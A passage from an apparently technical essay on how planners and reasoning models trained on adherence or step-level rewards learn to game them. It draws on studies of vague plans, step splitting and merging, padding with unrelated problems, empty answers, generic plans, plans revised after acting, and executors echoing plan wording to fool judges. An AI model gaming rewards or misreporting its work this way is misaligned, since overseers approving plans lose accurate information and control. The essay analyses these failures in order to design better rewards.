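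The study measured how generously judges grade weak strategies, which is not quite the same as how readily they accept vague ones, and newer models may grade better. Still, the gap between 0.48 and 0.89 suggests asking the judge about one step at a time. The judge would have to check what each step rules out as well as whether it sounds reasonable, or "consider the possible causes" will pass.

#### A vague plan costs little success

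A vague plan does less harm to an executor that needs the plan less. In *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to help other models with simulated science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. They point out that a capable executor can finish a task despite a poor plan by relying on its own planning, so the poor plan earns a high reward it did not deserve.

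Their results show how much a good plan helped executors of different strength. The scores below are average rewards out of 100 across the three environments. The last column applies the break-even formula to each gain, assuming that a vague plan is worth no more than no plan and raises adherence by 0.4, as in the invented example.

| Executor | Without a plan | With the trained planner's plan | Gain | Break-even weight |
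|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 59.4 | 19.9 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 82.2 | 6.7 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 88.1 | 3.6 | 0.08 |

With an adherence weight of 0.2, the weakest executor would earn more from the specific plan, and the other two would earn more from the vague one. A developer who upgraded the executor without changing the reward could therefore make a safe weight unsafe.

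The decline is partly a ceiling effect, since a model that already scores 84.5 has less room to improve. But the plans also closed a smaller share of the remaining gap, about 33% for Llama, 27% for GPT-4.1 and 23% for GPT-5. Even a strong executor might need the plan more on harder tasks. GPT-5 gained 7.1 points on household tasks in unfamiliar settings, compared with 1.9 on the science experiments.

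Liu and colleagues found a similar split among bug-fixing agents. Without the standard plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small fixed only slightly fewer bugs, because they had already learned much the same routine in training. The drop was larger for the two DeepSeek models, especially DeepSeek-R1, even though it had followed the plan least closely when it had one.

However, leaving a step out of a plan can hurt performance more than giving no plan. When Liu and colleagues removed only the step of reproducing the bug, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less often than they did with no plan, and both fixed notably fewer. A judge counting the trajectories a plan permits would include those that reproduce the bug, even if the plan doesn't mention it, but the executors behaved more as though the omission ruled it out. A planner that gets vaguer by dropping steps may therefore succeed much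 less often, while one that keeps every step but words it loosely may lose very little. When outcomes are also rewarded, planners are more likely to end up wording steps loosely than dropping them.

#### Training finds the vague plans

The closest evidence comes from models trained to write accurate long answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe how a model rewarded for the share of its claims that are true learns to write shorter, less detailed answers. One correct fact earns the same maximum reward as fifty with no errors, and is much easier to produce. A claim in an answer resembles a commitment in a plan, since each one is a chance to be wrong.

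In an early experiment that also counted detail, Chen and colleagues asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that specific details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Like plan steps that cannot fail, these facts were safe and beside the point.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called MiMo-7B with a reward of 1 if every claim in an answer was supported and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for thin content. On a test of questions about supplied documents, the share of fully supported answers rose from 35.0% to 82.3%, while the average number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2. Wang and colleagues call this evasive strategy of making fewer claims reward hacking.

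The penalty failed for the same reason that a low weight on success fails with plans. It was worth at most 0.2, so a thin answer still earned more whenever it was over 20 percentage points more likely to be free of errors. The model became evasive, but the share of its claims that were supported also rose, from 85.2% to 95.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried rewarding answers for containing as many claims as the original model's, which made the answers longer and less accurate.

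Neither study trained a planner, so applying their results to plans is an extrapolation. But vagueness seems easy for a model to find, because several attempts at the same task will include some plans that are looser than others, and training can gradually favour the looser ones. Reward hacking is not inevitable, though. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built flawed rewards by hand, and training exploited the flaw in five of nine settings.

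The training algorithm also changes how much effect a small adherence weight has. When every attempt at a hard bug fails, the attempts' rewards differ only in adherence. The form of Group Relative Policy Optimization described earlier divides by the spread of those rewards, so it reinforces a vague plan as strongly at a tiny adherence weight as at a large one. Chen and colleagues use a version that subtracts the group's average without dividing by the spread, so a small weight has only a small effect.

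### Honest flexibility and evasion

Some plans should still leave possibilities open, because the planner often writes them before it can know where the bug is.

A plan that is too definite can do harm. In the bug-fixing study, agents reliably fixed between 4 and 16 of the 497 bugs, depending on the model, only when they worked without the standard plan. Liu and colleagues found that the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug had led the agents to write faulty tests, then patch repeatedly in a failed attempt to pass them. Without the plan, the same models skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues warn that the models may have remembered some of these fixes from their training data, so the plan may be less to blame than it seems.

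A planner can leave a decision open and still rule things out, by stating what will settle it. Suppose the executor's test will point to either the delivery or the discount calculation, and the executor then edits one of them. Three plans treat the four possible runs differently:

| Test points to | Executor edits | "Correct delivery" | "Correct whichever the test points to" | "Correct delivery or discount" |
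|---|---|---|---|---|
| delivery | delivery | follows | follows | follows |
| delivery | discount | departs | departs | follows |
| discount | delivery | follows | departs | follows |
| discount | discount | departs | follows | follows |

The conditional plan and the plan that commits to delivery each rule out two of the four runs. The conditional plan rules out both wrong edits, while the committed plan rules out one wrong edit and one right one. "Correct delivery or discount" rules out none of the four runs, so an adherence reward favours it over the conditional plan. This gives the planner an incentive to drop the condition, which is the useful part of the plan.

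Asking whether a plan is as definite as the planner's information allows is a better test than counting what the plan excludes. For each point the plan leaves open, the judge or the overseer can check whether the planner already had enough information to decide. If it did, leaving the point open is evasive. If it didn't, the plan should state what the executor will find out and what it will do in each case, or at least when it will stop and plan again. "Investigate, then fix as appropriate" fails this test even if the planner hasn't opened any files, because the customer's report already describes how to trigger the double charge, and the plan could have started with those steps.

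The test avoids a problem with simply banning vague terms, as *PaperGym* does. Under such a ban, a planner can protect its score by inventing details it has no way of knowing, such as naming the delivery module because a plan that names something scores better.

The test is hard to apply because the judge needs to see what the planner had seen when it wrote the plan, including files and search results. Otherwise the judge can't tell whether the planner lacked a detail or left it out. The test should also cover what the planner could easily have found out. If missing information excuses a vague plan, the planner can deliberately read less of the code and get away with an easy plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, the agent can read the code before it proposes anything, so it has little excuse for not identifying the module that calculates delivery.

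A plan can also be too specific. The planner may know enough to spell out every line of the patch, but an engineer gains little from approving variable names, and an executor that has to follow them can't correct a small mistake. The test makes most sense for decisions the overseer would want to make or veto, such as which module to change, whether to touch customer data, and what result will count as a fix.

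## Step count: merging and splitting steps to raise the score

A vague plan scores well because more runs count as following it. A planner can also raise its score by merging or splitting steps, even when the same runs count as following the plan.

### The same work in five steps, seventeen or one

Suppose the plan to fix the shop's double delivery charge has five steps: open the delivery module, find the function that calculates the charge, write a test that removes and re-adds an item, run the test, and correct the calculation. The executor completes every step except the last. If the judge marks each step 1 or 0 and averages the marks, the run scores 4/5, or 0.80.

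Now suppose the planner splits each of the four easy steps into four smaller ones, so that opening the module becomes listing the folders, choosing one, finding the file and opening it. The plan has seventeen steps, the executor completes sixteen, and the score is 16/17, or 0.94. The executor has done the same work and the customer is still paying twice. In general, if the executor completes e easy steps and fails h hard ones, splitting each easy step into k pieces gives

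score = ke / (ke + h),

which gets closer to 1 as k grows.

The planner could also merge everything into one step, "test and correct the delivery calculation". The judge must then mark the step all or nothing. A strict judge gives 0 because the correction failed, but a lenient judge who sees most of the work done may give 1. The best way to cut the plan therefore depends on the judge and on how the marks are combined:

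| Score | Five steps | Seventeen steps | One step, strict judge | One step, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the marks | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the marks | 4 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest mark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Scoring a run by its lowest step mark removes the gain from splitting steps, but it makes longer plans more likely to lose marks through judge error. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of the steps that the executor completed, a flawless run gets full marks 95% of the time with one step, 77% with five and 42% with seventeen. The same problem affects any rule that depends on whether the executor carried out every step, such as the double-weighted question in one version of DeepEval's metric.

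Checking the plan for vagueness won't catch splitting, because the seventeen-step plan is, if anything, more detailed than the original. The longer plan is also harder for the engineer to review, because the one step she cares about is now mixed in with sixteen she doesn't care about.

### Splitting and merging in mathematics training

The training evidence comes from models that earned rewards for reasoning steps or critiques, so applying it to planners is an inference. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a model called Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 mathematics problems. A process reward model checked each step of a solution, explained its judgement, and then gave a verdict of 1 or 0 on the whole solution. The researchers compared several ways of turning these judgements into a reward. One of them was

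reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict,

with "correct" meaning correct according to the reward model. Solutions in the wrong format earned nothing.

Under this rule, the model learned to break simple operations into many small ones. One problem asks for every number base above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model solved it in 19 steps after 80 rounds of training and in 39 steps after 270 rounds. Converting the two numbers to base ten took two steps in the earlier solution and nine in the later one. Both solutions reach the right answer, but this rule produced the lowest test accuracy of the four compared.

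Inflating a solution's step count raises the reward only slightly. If one step is wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the share of correct steps from 18/19 to 38/39, which adds about 0.011 to the reward. But Rahman and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization, which can make a tiny gain count as much as a correct answer, as with the copied plans described earlier. Suppose all sixteen attempts in a group get the same verdict and contain one wrong step, and fifteen have 19 steps while one has 39. The long attempt then has an advantage of about 3.9, the same as if it were the only correct solution.

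Long solutions are also harder to check. Another of the rules, Selective Advantage, trains on a step only if the judgement of that step agrees with the result of the whole attempt. It reinforces correct steps in attempts that did better than average and discourages incorrect steps in attempts that did worse. Without a penalty on steps, solutions kept getting longer throughout training. The reward model judged the long ones poorly and marked few of their steps wrong, so the rule had few incorrect steps to discourage.

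A third rule, Global Step-Reward, had the opposite effect. If a solution has K steps, each correct step earns 1/K and each incorrect step loses 1/K. A fully correct solution therefore earns 1 in total, however many steps it has. But the rule then compares each step with the average step in the group, which favors correct solutions with fewer steps. Suppose fifteen solutions have ten correct steps worth 0.1 each, and one solution has a single correct step worth 1. The average step is worth about 0.106. Each step in the ten-step solutions falls about 0.006 below that average, for a total of about 0.06 per solution, while the single step in the one-step solution is about 0.89 above it.

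The model learned to put its whole solution into a single step. The reward model still tried to divide that step into parts, but it typically marked the first part correct, which was enough to earn the reward. It thus acted like the lenient judge in the last column of the table above.

Rahman and colleagues also found a cruder kind of padding. When they didn't limit each response to one answer, the model learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one response it gets a question about walking speed wrong, then multiplies a matrix by −1/2, and the reward model gives it full marks. Accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. The equivalent in a plan would be an extra step that is unrelated to the bug and always succeeds, such as tidying the layout of the delivery file.

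Judging steps can still help. On three of the test sets, Selective Advantage averaged 44.0% accuracy, compared with 41.1% for a reward that used only the reward model's final verdict and 38% for a reward based on the known correct answers. But whether the model improved or just learned to divide its solutions into steps differently depended on the details of the formula.

### Rewarding only the worst step

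Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the usual practice of adding rewards up. Since each step also collects credit for the rewards that follow it, a solution with more steps has more to collect. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest reward instead. If r₁ to rₙ are the rewards for the steps and step w is the worst, then

credit for step t = the lowest of rₜ, …, rₙ, if t is at or before w
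credit for step t = 0, if t comes after w.

Suppose the judge gives the four easy steps in the shop's plan 0.9 each and the failed correction 0.3. Summing the scores credits the opening step with 3.9, or with 14.7 after the planner splits the easy steps. PURE credits it with 0.3 in both cases, and the planner can raise that number only by changing the correction.

The researchers tested both versions on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using about 8,000 problems and a process reward model trained on human judgements of single steps. When they summed the step rewards, training collapsed at round 25, and by round 80 the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. When they used the lowest step reward, training stayed stable for more than 200 rounds and the model reached 49.3%.

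In one of their examples, a solution opens with three steps of thinking about the problem, which score well, followed by six steps of working, some of them incorrect. Summing the step scores made the thinking steps more likely and the incorrect working steps less likely, so the model learned to think about problems without solving them. A planner could similarly raise its score by filling a plan with steps like "consider the possible causes".

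Cheng and colleagues also saw solutions collapse into one very long step, but traced this to the baseline, the average that training subtracts from each reward. One version subtracted the average reward per step once for every step, so a solution with more steps lost more. The same arithmetic favours single-step solutions under Global Step-Reward. Cheng and colleagues avoided the collapse with a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

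They had less success with solutions that contain no steps at all. Around round 270, the model trained with the lowest reward began writing "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, and "Thank you" is not an error as an opening. Every time the researchers relied on the process reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average score to 53.3%.

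Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, got a similar result with a different reward model that also scores a solution by its worst step. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. Within 100 rounds the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The model answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

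This outcome was likely because the model had very little accuracy to lose by not trying. When Tiwari and colleagues trained the same small model with another reward model, its accuracy never rose above about 4%. A planner is in much the same position when its executor almost never fixes a particular bug. If the reward depends on the worst step, the easiest way for the planner to raise it is to leave out the step that fixes the bug and keep the steps that always succeed.

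### Extra points and repeated points

Changing how a reward counts can replace one kind of padding with another. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers, write a critique and pick the better one. Even strong models often picked the right answer for poor reasons, so the researchers added a reward for making the same points as a human critic.

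They first measured recall, the share of the human's points that also appear in the model's critique. Recall doesn't penalise extra points, and the model learned to produce far too many. If the human made two points, a critique with forty complaints has a recall of 1 as long as it includes both. The training reward rose while benchmark performance fell.

The researchers then switched to F1, which also accounts for precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's. The critique with forty complaints has a precision of 0.05 and an F1 of about 0.10. The switch worked for a while, but in longer training runs the model began repeating identical points. Its responses became very long, and the reward for critiques rose while the reward for picking the right answer fell.

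Wang and colleagues don't explain why repetition raised the reward, but the model scoring the critiques probably counted each copy as a separate match. Suppose the human made two points and the model being trained makes four, one of which matches. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. If the model then writes the matching point five more times, six of its nine points match, precision is 2/3 and F1 is 0.57. The researchers gave the reward whenever F1 was above 0.5, so the copies would earn it. They then instructed the scoring model to check for repetition first. They describe both failures without giving figures, so it is hard to tell how severe they were.

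A plan can repeat itself just as easily, as the sub-questions about Pam and Jim did in *Plan Before Search*.

### Would planners learn the same tricks?

In the mathematics experiments, the model wrote the steps and did the work in the same text, and the reward model judged whether each step was correct. An adherence judge only checks whether the executor did what the plan said. This probably makes padding easier, because an executor almost never fails to open a file, whereas even a trivial line of algebra can be wrong. Plans are usually much shorter than solutions, so an engineer reading them would notice if the plan for a small fix suddenly had 39 steps, but training normally runs on the judge's score alone.

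None of these experiments trained a planner on how closely its plans were followed while tracking how long or vague the plans became. PilotRL comes closest, but its single curve for plan quality doesn't settle whether length or vagueness changed. The risk to planners is therefore inferred from the mechanism and from results in related kinds of training.

### Longer plans and lower adherence

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* compared plans of different lengths and shapes without training any models. It tested DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified), running each experiment three times.

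In one experiment, each model wrote a plan and then worked through the task one action at a time with the plan in view. A program checked whether the model carried out every step that the program could match to an action, in the planned order. Extra actions in between did not count against the model. These are the percentages of DeepSeek-V4's runs that passed:

| Benchmark | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | More than 10 |
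|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| WebArena | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 24.7 |

The other two models show a similar decline. Gemma-4-26B followed 91.7% of its shortest plans on ALFWorld but only 4.8% of those with six or seven steps. Some groups of long plans contain few runs, so their figures are rough.

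The decline could occur even if models follow each step of a long plan as reliably as each step of a short one. If a model had an 80% chance of following each step, independently of the others, it would follow 41% of four-step plans in full, 33% of five-step plans and 21% of seven-step plans, which is close to DeepSeek-V4's results on ALFWorld. Models may also write longer plans for harder tasks. Whatever the cause, a reward based on this check would favour short plans. On Mind2Web, a plan of up to three steps was more than seven times as likely to pass as one of eight to ten.

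The program's judgements also agree only weakly with people's. On 100 ALFWorld runs, its kappa with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two annotators agreed with each other about as weakly, with a kappa of 0.35, so it is apparently hard even for people to say whether a run followed its plan.

### Plans that score worse and work better

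The researchers also built four executors, each for a different kind of plan, and ran all four on every task. The predefined executor follows a fixed plan to the end. The sequential executor carries out one step at a time and revises the rest of the plan when necessary. The hierarchical executor divides the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers. The search executor writes several plans, carries out each one, and has a judge choose the best run.

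Here adherence is the share of planned steps that the executor completed before its budget of actions ran out. For DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld's 134 tasks, the averages were:

| Kind of plan | Planned steps | Adherence | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 4.1 | 1.000 | 0.633 |
| Search | 3.3 | 0.996 | 0.918 |
| Predefined | 5.9 | 0.871 | 0.556 |
| Hierarchical | 13.1 | 0.812 | 0.840 |

An adherence reward would rank the sequential plans highest and the hierarchical plans lowest, even though the hierarchical plans solved 84% of the tasks and the sequential plans only 63%. The other two models also adhered least to hierarchical plans and solved more tasks with them than with sequential ones. The mismatch was larger for Gemma-4-26B, whose search plans had perfect adherence but the lowest success of the four kinds (0.495), while its hierarchical plans had the lowest adherence but the highest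 success (0.600).

DeepSeek-V4's search plans are a counterexample, with nearly perfect adherence and the best results. So high adherence is not a bad sign in itself, but on these tasks it is little help in choosing which kind of plan to use.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The sequential executor can rewrite its remaining steps as it goes, so its perfect adherence partly reflects the plan changing to fit the run. The search executor gets several complete attempts at each task, which would help even if its plans were no better. With three retries, the hierarchical executor using DeepSeek-V4 solved 96.3% of the ALFWorld tasks, more than the search executor did with the same model. An executor is also more likely to run out of actions before finishing a thirteen-step plan than a four-step one, so hierarchical plans may score low on adherence even if the executor rarely ignores them.

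A judge that scores the plan itself wouldn't have fixed the ranking. Gemma-4-26B scored ALFWorld plans by DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6-35B from 0 to 3 for how well they suited the task. The task-by-task correlations between these scores and success were no stronger than 0.181, so the scores accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success. Qwen3.6-35B's search plans had the lowest average quality, 1.94, and the highest success. Most kinds of plan averaged between 2.4 and 2.9, though, and scores that close to the maximum don't separate good plans from bad ones very well.

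The same study offers some evidence that following a plan helps. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 solved 44% of tasks with no plan, 48% with a plan in view but not enforced, and between 56% and 92% with the executors that enforced one. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 38% without a plan, 36% with a plan in view, and 44% with the hierarchical executor, the best of the four.

The models were not very good at choosing which kind of plan to use. When DeepSeek-V4 chose, it solved 72% of the ALFWorld tasks, but it would have solved 92% by always using search. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, letting the model choose did worse than always using the best single kind of plan. Showing the model a few examples of tasks paired with suitable plans raised success by up to 16 percentage points on ALFWorld but made little difference on Mind2Web. An adherence reward would push models towards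 the kinds of plan that are easiest to complete, but on SWE-bench Verified all three models did best with hierarchical plans, which tend to be the hardest to complete.

### Scoring against a reference plan

One reply is to stop letting the planner decide how many steps count. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, trained a planner for questions that require several tools in sequence, such as looking up a person, then a place, then a population. Each training question comes with a correct plan of m steps. The planner's plan earns 1/m for each position where it names the same tool as the correct plan, and steps beyond the m-th earn nothing. With a correct plan of four different tools, the rewards are:

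| Planner's plan | Reward |
|---|---|
| The correct four steps | 1.00 |
| The correct four steps, then two more | 1.00 |
| The correct plan with the first step split into two uses of the same tool | 0.25 |
| The correct plan without its first step | 0 |
| The correct plan with the first two steps swapped | 0.50 |

Splitting or dropping an early step greatly lowers the reward because it moves every later step out of position. Wang and colleagues say the rule also discourages plans that are too long, but extra steps at the end earn no reward and no penalty, so the planner has no reason to leave them off. The reward also doesn't depend on the description of each step. A planner that names the right tool and writes "find whatever is relevant" earns as much as one that names the same tool and writes a precise query.

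The trained planner still seems to have learned something useful. Paired with an executor of the same modest size, it answered 56.5% of questions on the ToolHop benchmark. The same base model trained by imitation on ToolHop's data answered 46.2%, and PEARL without its planning reward answered 23.4%. Giving the planner's plans to GPT-4o, a much larger model that had no part in the training, raised its success rate from 49.0% to 55.5%.

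This rule requires a correct reference plan for every training task. For the shop's bug, someone would already need to know that the fault is in the delivery calculation. A team could write reference plans for bugs it has fixed in the past, but many bugs can be fixed in more than one good way, and the rule would give the other ways a lower score. If two steps can happen in either order, such as reading the delivery module and reading the discount module, a planner that chooses the opposite order from the reference loses half its reward on a four-step plan. The rule also compares the plan only with the reference plan, not with the trajectory, so it gives the executor no reason to follow the plan that the engineer approved.

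Liu and colleagues' score for bug-fixing agents uses the standard plan as its reference, which takes less work to produce. One action per phase is enough, so splitting navigation into ten actions gains nothing. But the four phases are the same for every bug, so a plan can match them perfectly without mentioning the delivery module.

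## Generic and self-fulfilling plans: matching without guiding

A plan can rule out many courses of action and still not help with the task at hand. The plan "navigate, reproduce, patch, validate" allows only one of the 24 orders in which an executor could begin all four phases. But it rules out the same 23 orders for every bug, and it contains nothing about the shop's double delivery charge.

This is a generic plan, one that the planner would write unchanged for most tasks of its kind. A judge looking for vague wording may well pass it, because every step names a recognisable activity.

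### Guessing the task from the plan

One way to catch a generic plan is to check whether a reader can guess the task from it. For example, you could show a reader one plan and ten bug reports, and ask which report the plan belongs to. With the standard plan, the reader has a one in ten chance of being right. If the plan is "write a test that removes an item from the basket and puts it back, then count the delivery charges", the reader will pick the shop's bug at once.

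A plan that only restates the task also passes the test, since anyone could match "stop charging customers twice for delivery" to the right report. The test therefore also needs a check for empty plans. Good plans will share some steps, such as running the test suite at the end, which is fine as long as something in the plan depends on the particular bug.

An adherence reward gives the planner little reason to guide the executor. Suppose the planner names a module for each of ten bugs and is right about seven. On the other three, the executor finds the fault elsewhere and departs from the plan. A generic plan that lists only the four standard phases earns more if the executor works through those phases on nine of the ten bugs. The planner might name the right module more often if it read the code more carefully, but it can write the generic plan without reading any code.

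### Eight versions of the standard plan

Liu and colleagues collected 21,120 trajectories in eight settings: the standard plan, no plan and six variations. The trajectories also show how a generic plan affects the executor. Most of the results come from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

The table shows average plan compliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the runs that fixed the bug. The scoring program compared each run with the version of the plan the agent received. The last column compares the number of bugs fixed with the number fixed under the standard plan.

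| Change to the standard plan | GPT-5 mini | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat it every five steps | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.71 | more for all four |
| Leave out reproducing | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 | fewer for all four |
| Leave out validating | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.68 | far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Patch before reproducing | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.71 | fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
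| Also run existing tests, first and last | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.65 | fewer, but perhaps by chance for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| Also summarise the changes | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.68 | little change except for DeepSeek-R1, which fixed far fewer |

Compliance is a poor guide to which version of a plan works best. GPT-5 mini had its highest compliance score with the plan that left out reproducing the bug, a step it often skips anyway, but it fixed notably fewer bugs with that plan. When the researchers repeated the full plan every five steps, its compliance score was lower, at 0.75, but it fixed more bugs.

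DeepSeek-R1 shows the same pattern, but its figures are less reliable because in some runs it wrote commands in a format the agent software couldn't read and kept failing until the run ended. This happened on 349 bugs with the plan that left out reproduction and on 413 bugs with the plan that asked for a summary of the changes.

Agents with no plan still followed patterns. Devstral-small went through the four standard phases in most runs. GPT-5 mini did much the same, though it often skipped reproduction. The two DeepSeek models mostly navigated, patched and stopped.

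An agent that never saw the standard plan would still score ∛(1 × 1 × 4/5), or about 0.93, against it if its run went through all four phases in order and also ran some existing tests. Devstral-small averaged 0.92 in the runs where it had the plan, was repeatedly reminded of it, and fixed the bug. Agents without a plan fall back on workflows they learned in training, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent followed the plan or even had one.

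The generic plan still helped, since all four models fixed fewer bugs without it. The effect was especially strong for the DeepSeek models, whose runs became shorter and often ended with a premature patch. Reminders seem to have worked by bringing agents back from side tasks such as exploring unrelated folders, but compliance rose clearly only for DeepSeek-V3. A generic plan can help an agent as a checklist helps a pilot, even though it is the same every time. It is much less useful to the engineer who has to approve it, because she learns nothing from it about what the agent will change.

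Learned workflows also seem to carry over less well to unfamiliar bugs. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark designed to overlap less with training data, compliance was 13% lower on average. The agents gave up early on writing tests to reproduce the bug, and the DeepSeek models went back and forth between navigating and patching, often without validating anything. This comparison covers only 31 bugs, and compliance may have dropped because the bugs were harder, not because they were unfamiliar.

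### Planners that settle on one sequence

Planners can become generic even without a reward for following the plan. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Action Planning for Controllable LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Hu et al., 2026) examines systems that plan by choosing from a menu of actions, such as analysing the problem, breaking it into parts or checking the result. On a set of school arithmetic problems, DOTS planned "reason, then answer" for 77.6% of the problems and added a checking step for the rest. HiAR-ICL used two decomposition steps for 75.1%. CoM varied its plans more, but about 15% of them repeated the same action or skipped the reasoning.

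The researchers' own system, PG-HAP, trains a small planner to pick one action at a time for a frozen executor. A mask, which is a fixed list of allowed transitions, prevents the planner from repeating an action or answering before it has done any reasoning. The planner also earns a bonus for variety. It makes N attempts at each question, and if c of them use the same sequence of actions, each of those gets

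diversity = 1 − (c − 1) / (N − 1)

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.1 × diversity.

With eight attempts, a sequence that only one attempt uses earns the full bonus of 0.1. If five attempts share a sequence, each earns about 0.04, and if all eight do, they earn no bonus. Without the bonus, accuracy with the larger of the two main executors fell from 92.0% to 89.5% on the arithmetic problems and from 76.9% to 75.9% on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions about everyday facts.

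The bonus seems to help, but it doesn't reward plans for fitting the question. It compares attempts at the same question, so a planner that cycled through the same eight sequences on every question would earn the full bonus. If plans were free text, rewording the same plan eight times would probably be enough to earn it.

Another experiment suggests that the bonus can't prevent collapse by itself. When Zhou and colleagues removed the mask, apparently leaving the bonus in place, the planner chose "reason directly, then answer" for 98.8% of the arithmetic problems, and accuracy fell only to 91.4%. With a smaller executor, 96.3% of the plans contained loops and accuracy fell more, from 85.1% to 82.0%.

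It is hard to say how much the more varied plans helped. The best single sequence, used for every arithmetic problem, scored 89.2%, 2.9 points below the full system. But the collapsed planner, which also used one sequence for almost every problem, scored 91.4%, only 0.6 points below. In either case, a capable executor loses fairly little accuracy with a generic plan, as it does with a vague one, so rewarding correct answers gives the planner only a weak incentive to write specific ones.

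The full system's plans did vary with the type of question. For arithmetic, the most common plan, at 59.1%, was to analyse, reason and answer. On StrategyQA, 38.4% of plans were to recall facts, reason from them and then answer. A reader could probably tell from these plans which dataset a question came from, but not which question it was.

### Four ways a plan can fulfil itself

A self-fulfilling plan matches the trajectory because it predicts the trajectory, records it or changes to fit it, not because it guided the executor. Unlike a generic plan, it may be full of detail about the task. This can happen in four main ways.

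#### Predicting what the executor would do anyway

In the earlier example, the executor corrects the delivery calculation in 60 of 100 runs. A planner rewarded for each match will learn to write "correct the delivery calculation", because that is the executor's most common choice. The plan names a module, and a reader could match it to the right bug report, but it would still match 60 runs if the executor ignored it.

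Actions should be easiest to predict when the same model plans and acts, because the same habits shape both. A generic plan is a broad case of this, since it predicts a habit that the executor shows on nearly every task.

#### Revising the plan after each step

Suppose the approved plan is to correct the delivery calculation. This proves difficult, so the executor hides the second charge on the basket page instead, and the planner updates the plan to include that change. A judge that compares the work only with the latest plan will find a perfect match, even though the executor did not complete the main step that the engineer approved.

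In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, the sequential executor had perfect adherence on household tasks partly because it rewrote its remaining steps as it went.

A revised plan can still guide the executor if the revision comes before the action, as when the planner reads a test result and then changes the next step. PG-HAP works entirely this way, because its planner chooses each action only after seeing the result of the previous one. A revision made after the action it describes only records that action. Scoring each step against the latest plan that existed before the executor took it would remove the reward for these late revisions, though an overseer would still need to know which version she had approved.

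#### Writing the plan after finding the solution

An agent may work out the whole answer before it writes the plan. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* describes this problem for models rewarded when their plan follows their preplan, the analysis they write first. The easiest way to make the two agree is to work out the solution in the preplan and repeat it in the plan.

The researchers therefore wrote a program that looks for signs of a worked solution in the preplan and scores it from 0 to 6. During training, each point above 2 lowers the model's reward by 0.1. The adherence reward can add at most 0.1, so a single point above 2 cancels it. The researchers also used the program to filter the model's training examples. They discarded one preplan that already stated the intermediate results and the exact procedure, even though the final answer was correct.

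Adding this penalty to the reward for correct answers raised one model's score on a hard competition from 46.7% to 53.3%, or two more problems out of thirty. This suggests the penalty is useful, but the comparison does not clearly show how often a model would exploit the adherence reward without it.

For the shop's bug, a plan written after the diagnosis may be the best kind. The engineer would much rather approve a precise correction than a guess, and in Claude Code's plan mode she can still reject it before the agent edits anything. However, the agent made its choices before writing the plan, so she may never learn which other fixes it considered. High adherence to such a plan also shows little about whether the agent would follow one that someone else wrote. If the agent writes the plan after making the edit, the engineer can no longer reject the edit before it happens.

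#### Echoing the plan's wording

An executor can also make the record look like the plan by repeating the plan's words. While editing the basket page, it might write, "I am now correcting the delivery calculation, as planned." A judge that reads this commentary may mark the step complete. The copying in *Plan Before Search* was a simple version of this.

Scoring an agent's actions without its commentary is a better defence. Under Liu and colleagues' program, an agent can't get credit for the validation phase by claiming to have validated the patch, though a test that checks nothing would still count.

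### The shopper's list and the detective's list

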